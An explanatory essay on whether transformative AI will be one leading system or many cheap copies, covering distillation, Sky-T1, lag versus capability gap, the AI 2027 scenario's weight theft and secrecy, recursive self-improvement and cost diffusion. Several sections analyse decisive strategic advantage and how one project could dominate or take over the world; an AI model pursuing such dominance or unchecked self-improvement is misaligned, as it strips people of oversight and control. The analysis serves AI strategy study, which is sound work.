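# Whether transformative AI will be one leading system or many cheap copies, and what each means for safety

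## What does it mean for transformative AI to be one system or many copies?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who expect it forecast one system, or a few, far ahead of everything else. Others forecast that imitators will match the first such system within months and at a fraction of the cost, with uneven quality and little regard for the original developer's legal rights. A good deal of AI safety depends on which forecast is right, because a careful developer can hold back a system that nobody else has, but loses that option once thousands of other people are running it.

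### The $450 model

In January 2025, NovaSky, a research team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1-32B-Preview and said it had cost less than $450 to train. Sky-T1 is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in a long chain of steps before it answers. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) reports the researchers' claim that it beat OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model, on math and coding tests.

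NovaSky's own announcement, *Sky-T1*, supports a smaller claim. It compares the model with o1-preview, the weaker version that OpenAI had released first. Sky-T1 scored 43.3 against o1-preview's 40.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems and 82.4 against 81.4 on another mathematics test, but 56.8 against 75.2 on a test of graduate-level science.

The $450 paid for 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a cloud company's list price. NovaSky used that time to give extra training to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already built and released for free. Most of the training data came from another free Alibaba model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which NovaSky rated about level with o1-preview. The team collected QwQ's worked solutions, threw out those with wrong answers, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini tidy the format, and trained on about 17,000 examples. The $450 did not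 include the larger cost of developing these models, which other companies had already paid.

Nathan Helm-Burger, who writes about AI safety, saw Sky-T1 as a small example of a common pattern in the history of engineering. Once people know something is possible and have rough clues about how it works, another group soon builds a shoddy version. If there is a market for it, that version improves until it is close to the original. He expected the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, if a company builds it and lets the public use it. So he asked how long the world would take to produce a "$450" AGI.

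Helm-Burger worried about what people who copied the first AGI would do with their copy. Suppose only the inventors' restraint and government oversight stop the first AGI from building a stronger successor. A copyist might not show the same restraint. Not using the AGI to improve itself sacrifices capability for safety, so anyone who refuses that sacrifice gains an advantage. If an inferior copy is good enough to improve itself, its later versions will not stay inferior for long. Helm-Burger called this path plausible but not certain, and wanted a plan that covers it.

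Another commenter replied that Sky-T1 shows how easy it is to make a shoddy copy, but shows nothing about reverse engineering or independently inventing the same thing. NovaSky's recipe cannot produce o1 unless something like o1 already exists, so it lets a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. The commenter also thought attempts to rebuild o1 were still falling short, though an open replication might be only a couple of months away.

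The reply is right about the recipe, but most of the worry remains. Helm-Burger's copyist only needs copying to produce a system that can do AI research. After that, the gains come from the research rather than from the teacher. The real disagreement is therefore about whether a system below the leader's level is capable enough for self-improvement to take off, and Sky-T1 is not evidence either way.

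### The terms

Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a broader term than AGI. A system that outperforms people across a wide range of jobs might qualify. That uncertainty is a weakness of the definition, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that, even with such examples, it is far from obvious what would make the resulting change comparable to the industrial revolution.

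The term "transformative AI" is at least clear about the size of the change, which is comparable to the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. That change was also much larger than what people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution". He added that AI could make such a change unstoppable decades before most of it is visible, as the industrial revolution may have been by 1810.

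A change of that size has not happened yet, so the evidence about copying comes from frontier systems, the most capable AI systems at a given date. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, was one in late November 2026. That month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it led all public models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score over many tests. The leader is the developer of the most capable system, and a follower is a developer that reaches the same level later.

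A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Sky-T1 is an open-weight model because anyone may download its roughly 32 billion weights. Outsiders can use Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, only through a service its developer controls.

Open source requires more than open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open source. But NovaSky published its data and code, and a public consortium in Switzerland did the same for a national model.

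Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained an Alibaba model on them, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation. A cheap copy, or informally a knock-off, is a system that approaches a frontier system at much lower cost by using that system's outputs, weights or its developer's published ideas. Sky-T1, which draws mainly on QwQ, is an example.

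Two measures of how far a follower is behind the frontier are easy to confuse. The lag is the time between a frontier system reaching some level of ability and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower on the same date. If F(t) is the best closed model's score on date t and s is the follower's score on that date, the lag is t minus the first date on which F reached s, and the gap is F(t) − s.

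yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a case from June 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, and that is the lag. Claude Fable 5 meanwhile stood at 60, so the gap was nine points. If the leader speeds up, the gap can widen while the lag stays where it was.

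The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates it from the day a model's weights become public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its score had not changed, but another 29 days had passed without a better open model.

### Four questions that people run together

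People discussing "one AI or many" usually mix four questions that need separate answers: who builds transformative AI first, how soon others follow, how good the followers' systems are, and who controls the systems and is responsible for what they do.

The number of companies that develop transformative AI doesn't determine how many organisations run it. Suppose a single company invents it years ahead of anyone else and publishes the weights. Within a week, hundreds of operators are running it. If three companies instead get there in the same month and all keep their models closed, only those three organisations run it, and a government could send an order to each of them.

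Inventing a system and running it are already separate businesses. Fireworks, an American company, runs open-weight models for other firms. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts its traffic at over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Inc. Russia lists Uber and Shopify among Fireworks' clients, and reports that two security breaches in the autumn exposed the data of several customers, including Uber and the software company Notion. A client would take a complaint about the breaches to Fireworks rather than to the model's developer.

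*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, stresses that nobody can recall weights after release and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards by training the model further. A developer that wants to take responsibility for its open-weight model therefore has few ways to do so.

It is harder than it looks to tell who is first, because the public sees only what companies announce. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, in its table of models. A follower could be three months behind the best public model and much further behind one that the leader has not released.

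How quickly a copy appears is also a poor guide to its quality, which has to be judged task by task. Sky-T1 arrived within months of o1-preview and matched it in mathematics but not in science. Much larger models are uneven too. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But in cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model it tested six to seven months behind. Mozilla gives a starker example from a test that hid several facts in a very long document, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 41%.

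### Four outcomes

Different answers to the four questions give different worlds. Four of them cover most of what forecasters argue about.

| Outcome | Who is first, and how soon others follow | How good the rest are | Who controls the systems and answers for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | One developer; the others arrive too late to matter | Far below | One company, or the state that commands it |
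| A few comparable leaders | Several developers within weeks or months of each other | About equal among the leaders; nobody else counts | A handful of companies and their governments |
| Leaders with a trailing mass of cheap systems | A few leaders; many others some months later | Uneven, and below the leaders overall | A handful at the top; below them, anyone with the hardware |
| Near parity | Many developers at almost the same time | About equal | Thousands of operators, with nobody in charge |

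In a world with one dominant system, the leader may have what writers on AI strategy call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They call it a multipolar outcome when several actors have comparable advanced AI and none can dominate. Near parity and a world with a few comparable leaders are both multipolar.

As of December 2026, the field looks most like a group of leaders with many other models trailing them. In the late-November standings that Tom's Hardware described, Anthropic was first, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came after OpenAI, Google and Meta. Below them are many cheaper models, some small enough to run on a home computer.

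Open models are arguably near parity with closed ones instead. PYMNTS reported in November that the gap had narrowed again, and Mozilla wrote in September that open models had caught up on capability and price. But Mozilla campaigns for open software, and its own ranking still had closed models in the top four places and open ones in the next four. Artificial Analysis has also rebuilt its index since then, which explains some of the difference between the autumn's optimistic and pessimistic headlines.

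The systems described above have not transformed the world. If a leader's system became able to do most AI research by itself, the present arrangement could give way quite quickly to one dominant system, or to near parity if Helm-Burger is right about knock-offs.

### Cheap, open, Chinese and copied

These four words describe separate properties, and a model can have any of them without the others, but coverage of this subject uses them interchangeably. In the case of Sky-T1, an American university copied a Chinese company's teacher model.

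Many open models come from outside China. Amazon's Ergo leads the American open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in November, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight. Some Chinese models are closed, including Qwen 4, which Alibaba offers only through its own service.

Open models are not necessarily cheap. Mozilla put the price of September's best open model at 60% of the closed leader's, and DeepSeek raised its prices in August. Meanwhile, Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 a fifth lower than the previous version, Inc. Russia reported. "Cheap" can also mean cheap to train, to run or to buy. NovaSky's $450 covers only the last stage of training.

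"Copied" is the hardest to establish, because outsiders rarely see what a company trained on. Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that on 30 September 2026 OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. In October the news site The Information cited unnamed people who said Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody had published the server logs, account records or training data that would settle the matter, and that similar outputs alone prove nothing. Moonshot had earlier denied building its models by distillation. The accusation may well be true, but it is unproven.

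It does not extend to every Chinese developer, either. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

Many low-cost and open-weight models also contain original research. The *'DeepSeek' directory*, an online bibliography, lists a series of the company's own technical papers, on subjects from economical model design to theorem proving. According to Mediafax, Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and architecture explain part of their progress, while Washington gives much of the credit to the use of American models. Both explanations can apply to the same model. Sky-T1 is a copy by any definition, but its makers still discovered that adding coding examples to the training data lowered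 the model's score on competition mathematics from 43.3 to 36.7, and that the score recovered only after they added harder math and coding problems.

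## Why might one system pull so far ahead that copies do not matter?

Someone can expect one system to dominate and still accept that imitators will be only months behind. Once AI systems do most AI research, a few months might matter far more than they do now, because the leader's system would spend that time improving itself. By the time a follower matched the version it set out to copy, the leader's current version would be too far ahead to catch.

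### Where the argument comes from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement", defended a version of this idea in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one other on average, but grows by itself if each sets off slightly more than one. While humans do the research, improving the AI does not make the researchers smarter. Once the AI does the research, each improvement helps to produce the next. People could then keep up with its growth only if further improvements got harder at just the right rate, which Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect.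 He also thought that a system rewriting its own code would need little from the outside world, so a single project could go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. Hanson instead expected progress to keep coming from many firms that trade and copy ideas.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He said a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a page from an online reading group on the book, describes a "crossover" point, after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself. Bostrom also thought recalcitrance would probably decline. He concluded that the takeoff, the passage from roughly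 human-level AI to superintelligence, would probably be fast or medium, though he didn't exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* disputes the argument. The argument is weaker if recalcitrance rises, as it does in fields where researchers find the easy improvements first.

The leading system might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. According to a 2020 blog summary of *Superintelligence*, he thought a lead of months might be enough for the first superintelligence to stop its rivals. Whether it is enough depends on how long the takeoff lasts. With a three-month lead, the leader would finish a three-week takeoff before the runner-up started, but the two would go through nearly all of a ten-year takeoff together.

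### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose capability doubles every four months and a follower is four months behind the leader, so it has half the leader's capability. Now suppose AI-driven research cuts the leader's doubling time to one month, and the follower gets the same speed-up four months later. In this table, the leader's capability when it speeds up is set to 1.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Follower as a share of leader |
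|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.59 | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.71 | 18% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.84 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 6% |

After four months the follower has one sixteenth of the leader's capability. From then on both double every month, so the share stays at one sixteenth. The follower's share is 2^(−L/d), where L is the lag and d is the doubling time. In this example the lag stays at four months, but the follower goes from one doubling behind the leader to four because the doubling time falls from four months to one.

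This all assumes the lag stays fixed. If the follower never gets the speed-up, perhaps because it has too few chips, then after eight months the leader is at 256 and the follower is at 2. The lag has grown to seven months, and the follower has fallen to 1/128 of the leader's level. But if faster research also makes copying faster, and the lag drops to one month, the follower is back at half the leader's level. Acceleration helps the leader pull away only if the doubling time falls proportionally more than the lag does.

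It is also unclear what "half the capability" means. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's composite of many benchmarks. One extra point on the index multiplies capability by about 2.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, but it would be silly to say that it gave its owner 2.7 times as much power over the world. On this scale, a follower with one sixteenth of the leader's capability is less than three points behind. The economists chose the scale for convenience, and their conclusions don't depend on it. But any claim about who could dominate whom depends on how capability turns into power, which the calculation doesn't address.

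### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

By 2019, many people who thought about AI strategy believed an intelligence explosion inside one project was unrealistic. They expected continuous growth across many projects, with trade and theft keeping the projects at similar levels. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that picture but argued that one project might still win. He started from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

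Kokotajlo began with history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead would have then. Kokotajlo admitted that he was no historian, and the claim is about what countries could have done rather than what any did.

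In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them, and it can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover more. Kokotajlo offered the model in answer to the usual objection that a project could pull this far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

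Hoarding research only works if it doesn't leak. Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying would not speed up along with research, because people and institutions would still move at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks more than one company does. Rivals could also pool their research, but he expected this to be harder than organizing a trade embargo, and a successful coalition would count as another project that might win.

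He put the chance that such a takeoff would include a project able to take over the world at 30% or more. He mistakenly equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers give five to 50 years, and five is well short of 30.

Kokotajlo later found a worse mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If research speeds up and the rival finds 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put it less than four months behind.

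When every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart, which is the fixed lag in the table above. If the leader instead discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

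He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still thought a lead of months to a few years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably get one.

Copying makes it harder for one system to pull far ahead. Published methods, open weights and answers collected from a leader's model all help every follower progress. A lone winner therefore needs to make a large part of its progress in private and keep that progress secret.

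### The private lead in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind at the end of 2025. OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research above all and uses them to develop the next model.

The scenario tracks the effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. It covers only improvements in algorithms, which account for about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes total progress only about five times faster.

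In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself. It has Agent-2 in January 2027 but doesn't release it, and in July the public gets only a smaller, cheaper version of Agent-3. Around then, the other American companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. Imitators can't collect answers from a model they aren't allowed to use, so they copy a public model after OpenBrain already has a better one.

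In the scenario, a rival also obtains an exact copy of a model and still remains behind. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to steal Agent-2's weights in fragments from about 25 servers in less than two hours. This gives the weights to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. In August, DeepCent is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace. Its AI systems speed up its algorithmic progress by a factor of 10, compared with 25 in America. DeepCent is two months behind, but at 25 times the ordinary rate, two months is enough for about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

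AI 2027 attributes the gap between OpenBrain and China mainly to compute. In its scenario, China has 10% of the world's supply in August 2027, and OpenBrain alone has 20%. Chips matter more when AI does the research, because they determine how many AI researchers a company can run and how many experiments those researchers can do. Research needed a lot of compute even before AI did much of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Someone who steals a model's weights benefits from the experiments behind it but still needs compute to run new ones.

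So far, a large advantage in compute has not produced a large advantage in capability. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says democracies have a substantial lead in compute, yet it describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on model intelligence. Anthropic campaigns for tighter export controls on chips, so it has little reason to play down what the lead in chips has achieved. People who expect one system to pull far ahead have to rely on the plausible prediction that compute will matter more once AI runs the research.

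OpenBrain's American rivals are a bigger problem for the scenario. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the scenario focuses on a contest between OpenBrain and DeepCent and overlooks companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would probably remain significant players. The scenario's own figures support this objection. In August 2027, American companies together have 70% of the world's compute, and OpenBrain's domestic rivals have two and a half times as much as OpenBrain. OpenBrain gets ahead of them by using its chips better, and the White House draws up a plan to seize their data centers and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened. A government might do that, but the single winner would then owe its position to a presidential order as much as to self-improving AI.

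Secrets also leak through staff. In the scenario, OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Employees who change jobs take those secrets with them. The government responds with security clearances, dismissals and wiretaps, but the last Chinese spy remains until August. A company without government help would struggle to stop these leaks, although less would leak if AI systems made most of the discoveries and few people understood them.

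A leader also needs money to keep its work private. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a leader could "go quiet" for about five years on investors' money, and pointed to DeepMind, which was losing its parent company around a billion dollars a year. OpenBrain spends $40 billion on compute in 2026 and earns $35 billion. A company spending that much has to sell access or persuade investors to cover far larger losses than DeepMind's. Cunningham and colleagues note that real AI companies still finance their spending largely from outside investment rather than revenue, so a quiet period is possible for as long as investors are willing to fund it. Selling a weaker model while keeping the best one inside, as OpenBrain does, brings in money but gives imitators a model to work with.

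Lifland said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the authors wanted the AI 2027 scenario to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but they accepted that so they could make specific claims that people could check. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

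In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project found that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the pace its scenario had predicted. If everything in the scenario slows to that pace, an AI coder that outperforms every human engineer would arrive in early 2028 instead of March 2027. AI Futures Project also conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, partly because a study that found AI slowing programmers down had not yet come out.

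A score of 65% is respectable for a forecast that many people found absurd. But the score concerns how fast AI improves, and it is very little evidence about whether one company will pull far ahead of the others. Nobody can yet grade the chapters in which OpenBrain's lead becomes decisive, because they are set in 2027.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Every version of the argument requires AI to greatly accelerate AI research. There is good evidence that AI now does a growing part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report, describes a test in which a system must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1%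 in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so the estimate warrants some caution.

However, Anthropic has not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible because the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If the work Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.35 times faster. This is not an estimate of the real effect, since Claude helps with the other work too, but it shows how speeding up a large share of the work can produce a modest overall gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

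Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how much acceleration would be enough. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stop growing. It happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1, much as in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

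The paper estimates the return to research by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the return at 1. It also estimates that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5% on its scale. The extra research effort from better AI then has to exceed 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15, which means each additional point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

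There is almost no direct data on that last quantity, so they made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was not clear that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

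The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points. But these are averages over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The gain per point for the latest models could be much higher than the 9% average. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger, and that their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

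Anthropic expects something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the company's three possible futures. Progress could stall because of limits on energy and chips, AI could make staff much more productive while people keep control of the direction, or AI could improve itself without people. Anthropic placed itself in the second future and thought a stall unlikely because it had not seen progress flatten so far.

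If several companies have models of similar quality, they all pass the threshold at about the same time, so passing it would not by itself produce a lone winner. How far apart they end up still depends on how the lag between them compares with the doubling time. But a small difference in technical skill could then become a large difference in power, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the dangers of rapid acceleration.

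They also think acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones, at least at first. AI systems can practice optimizing code or proving theorems without waiting for human feedback, because computers can check the results. Much of what a company or government would need to do to dominate others is slower and messier. A leader could have a system that excels at AI research and still be ordinary at running factories or winning over allies, in which case its lead on benchmarks would exaggerate its strategic advantage.

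Even inside AI research, the acceleration may come in spurts. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, optimizing it can at most double its speed. Better algorithms may also need more compute before they are useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. A leader in that position would have to wait for its new data centers, and its followers could catch up in the meantime.

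## Why might capability spread to many cheap systems instead?

One developer can pull far ahead only if it makes improvements that its rivals neither find nor copy in time. Several forecasters think this will be rare. They expect AI to progress the way most industries do, through many groups making small improvements, and they expect each new ability to become much cheaper in the years after it first appears.

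### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, asks how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large pieces. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he accepts that a team that found one big lump might get far ahead of the others. But research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from many small advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that, judging by how often researchers cite each paper, academic progress isn't lumpy in any field. If AI progress is similar, one company is unlikely to make most of it.

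This is good evidence about typical innovations but weaker evidence about exceptional ones. Hanson says that bigger advances happen occasionally, and one at the right moment might be enough to put a single system ahead. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too long. He could be wrong about the date and still right about the size of most advances, but the mistake is a reason to be careful about predicting AI from the history of other technologies.

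AI Impacts, a research group, measures a jump in technology by how many years of earlier progress it is worth. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group's researchers say they have seen no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are extremely rare. They consider the question open. Even a modest jump could matter here, because a year's progress arriving all at once, though unremarkable in the history of most technologies, is three times a four-month lag.

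In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson compares his view with that of the engineer Eric Drexler, whose report *Reframing Superintelligence* came out the same year. Drexler expected powerful AI to consist of many specialized services, often from separate firms, with agents as one class of product among others. Each service's task would be so narrow that taking over the world would do little to help complete it. He also separated being good at a task from learning to become good at it. A translation service, for instance, would not do the research that produces a better one.

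Hanson recalls that Marx and Engels expected one monopolist to dominate each industry, and those monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. Most industries still have several competing firms. But AI companies have not built what Drexler described either. They train one very large general-purpose model and adapt it to thousands of tasks, rather than training a separate model for each. Much of the capability therefore sits in a single large model, which few companies can afford to train. Drexler's description fits the businesses that build on these models better than the companies that train them.

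### A weaker version always comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the better one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. The weaker system would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better one. The owner of the better system would therefore face rivals who already had very capable AI.

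According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This would still feel extremely fast, since output now takes about 25 years to double. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers didn't succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of a failed plane, and no slightly worse atomic bomb came before the first one. No cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin. He also gave an example from evolution, where neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only humans built spaceships.

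Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a simple change could have a huge effect on that ability. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he argued that they should already have found any simple change that would make those systems ten times better. Yudkowsky responded that evolution had not selected humans for nuclear engineering either, but brains that evolved for making handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to do it.

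Christiano has the better argument about abilities that companies measure and sell. His argument is weaker for abilities nobody is testing for, because they could improve a lot before anyone noticed.

Even if he is right that progress will be gradual, the technology may not reach many people. The same company might build both the weaker version and the better one. Steady progress can also leave a large gap in power between the leader and its followers. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. A follower one year behind would still be at 66 when the leader reached 200. Gradual progress helps followers only if they can get the weaker systems, or the knowledge behind them, at a price they can afford.

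### Three times cheaper every year

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modeled how falling costs affect rich and poor developers. Their equation is:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts it into a number of calculations, and f_a converts those calculations into the model's performance, p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Any given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Any given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Because the richest developers benefit from this too, they reach new levels of performance first.

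Training costs have fallen steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a fall by a factor of about three each year.

Suppose training a model with some new ability costs $1 billion, and the price then falls by two-thirds every year. A leading company spends $1 billion on each training run, a smaller company $100 million, a university group $1 million and a hobbyist $10,000. Their budgets stay the same.

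| Year | Cost of the original ability | What the leader's $1 billion would have cost in year 0 | Who can now train the original ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | The leader |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion | The leader |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion | The leader |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion | The smaller company as well |
| 7 | $457,000 | $2.2 trillion | The university group as well |
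| 11 | $5,600 | $177 trillion | The hobbyist as well |

The last row extends the trend too far to be reliable, but the table shows how both forecasts can be true at once. The original ability spreads from one developer to anybody with $10,000, while the leader is first to every new level and the smaller company reaches each one about 2.1 years later. People worried about a particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, should therefore expect it to spread, but the leader's newest system matters more to anyone worried about which company is strongest.

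The delay depends only on the ratio of the budgets and the rate at which costs fall. If the leader spends k times as much as the follower and costs fall by a factor of g each year, the delay is log k / log g years. The hobbyist's delay is 10.5 years because the leader spends 100,000 times as much.

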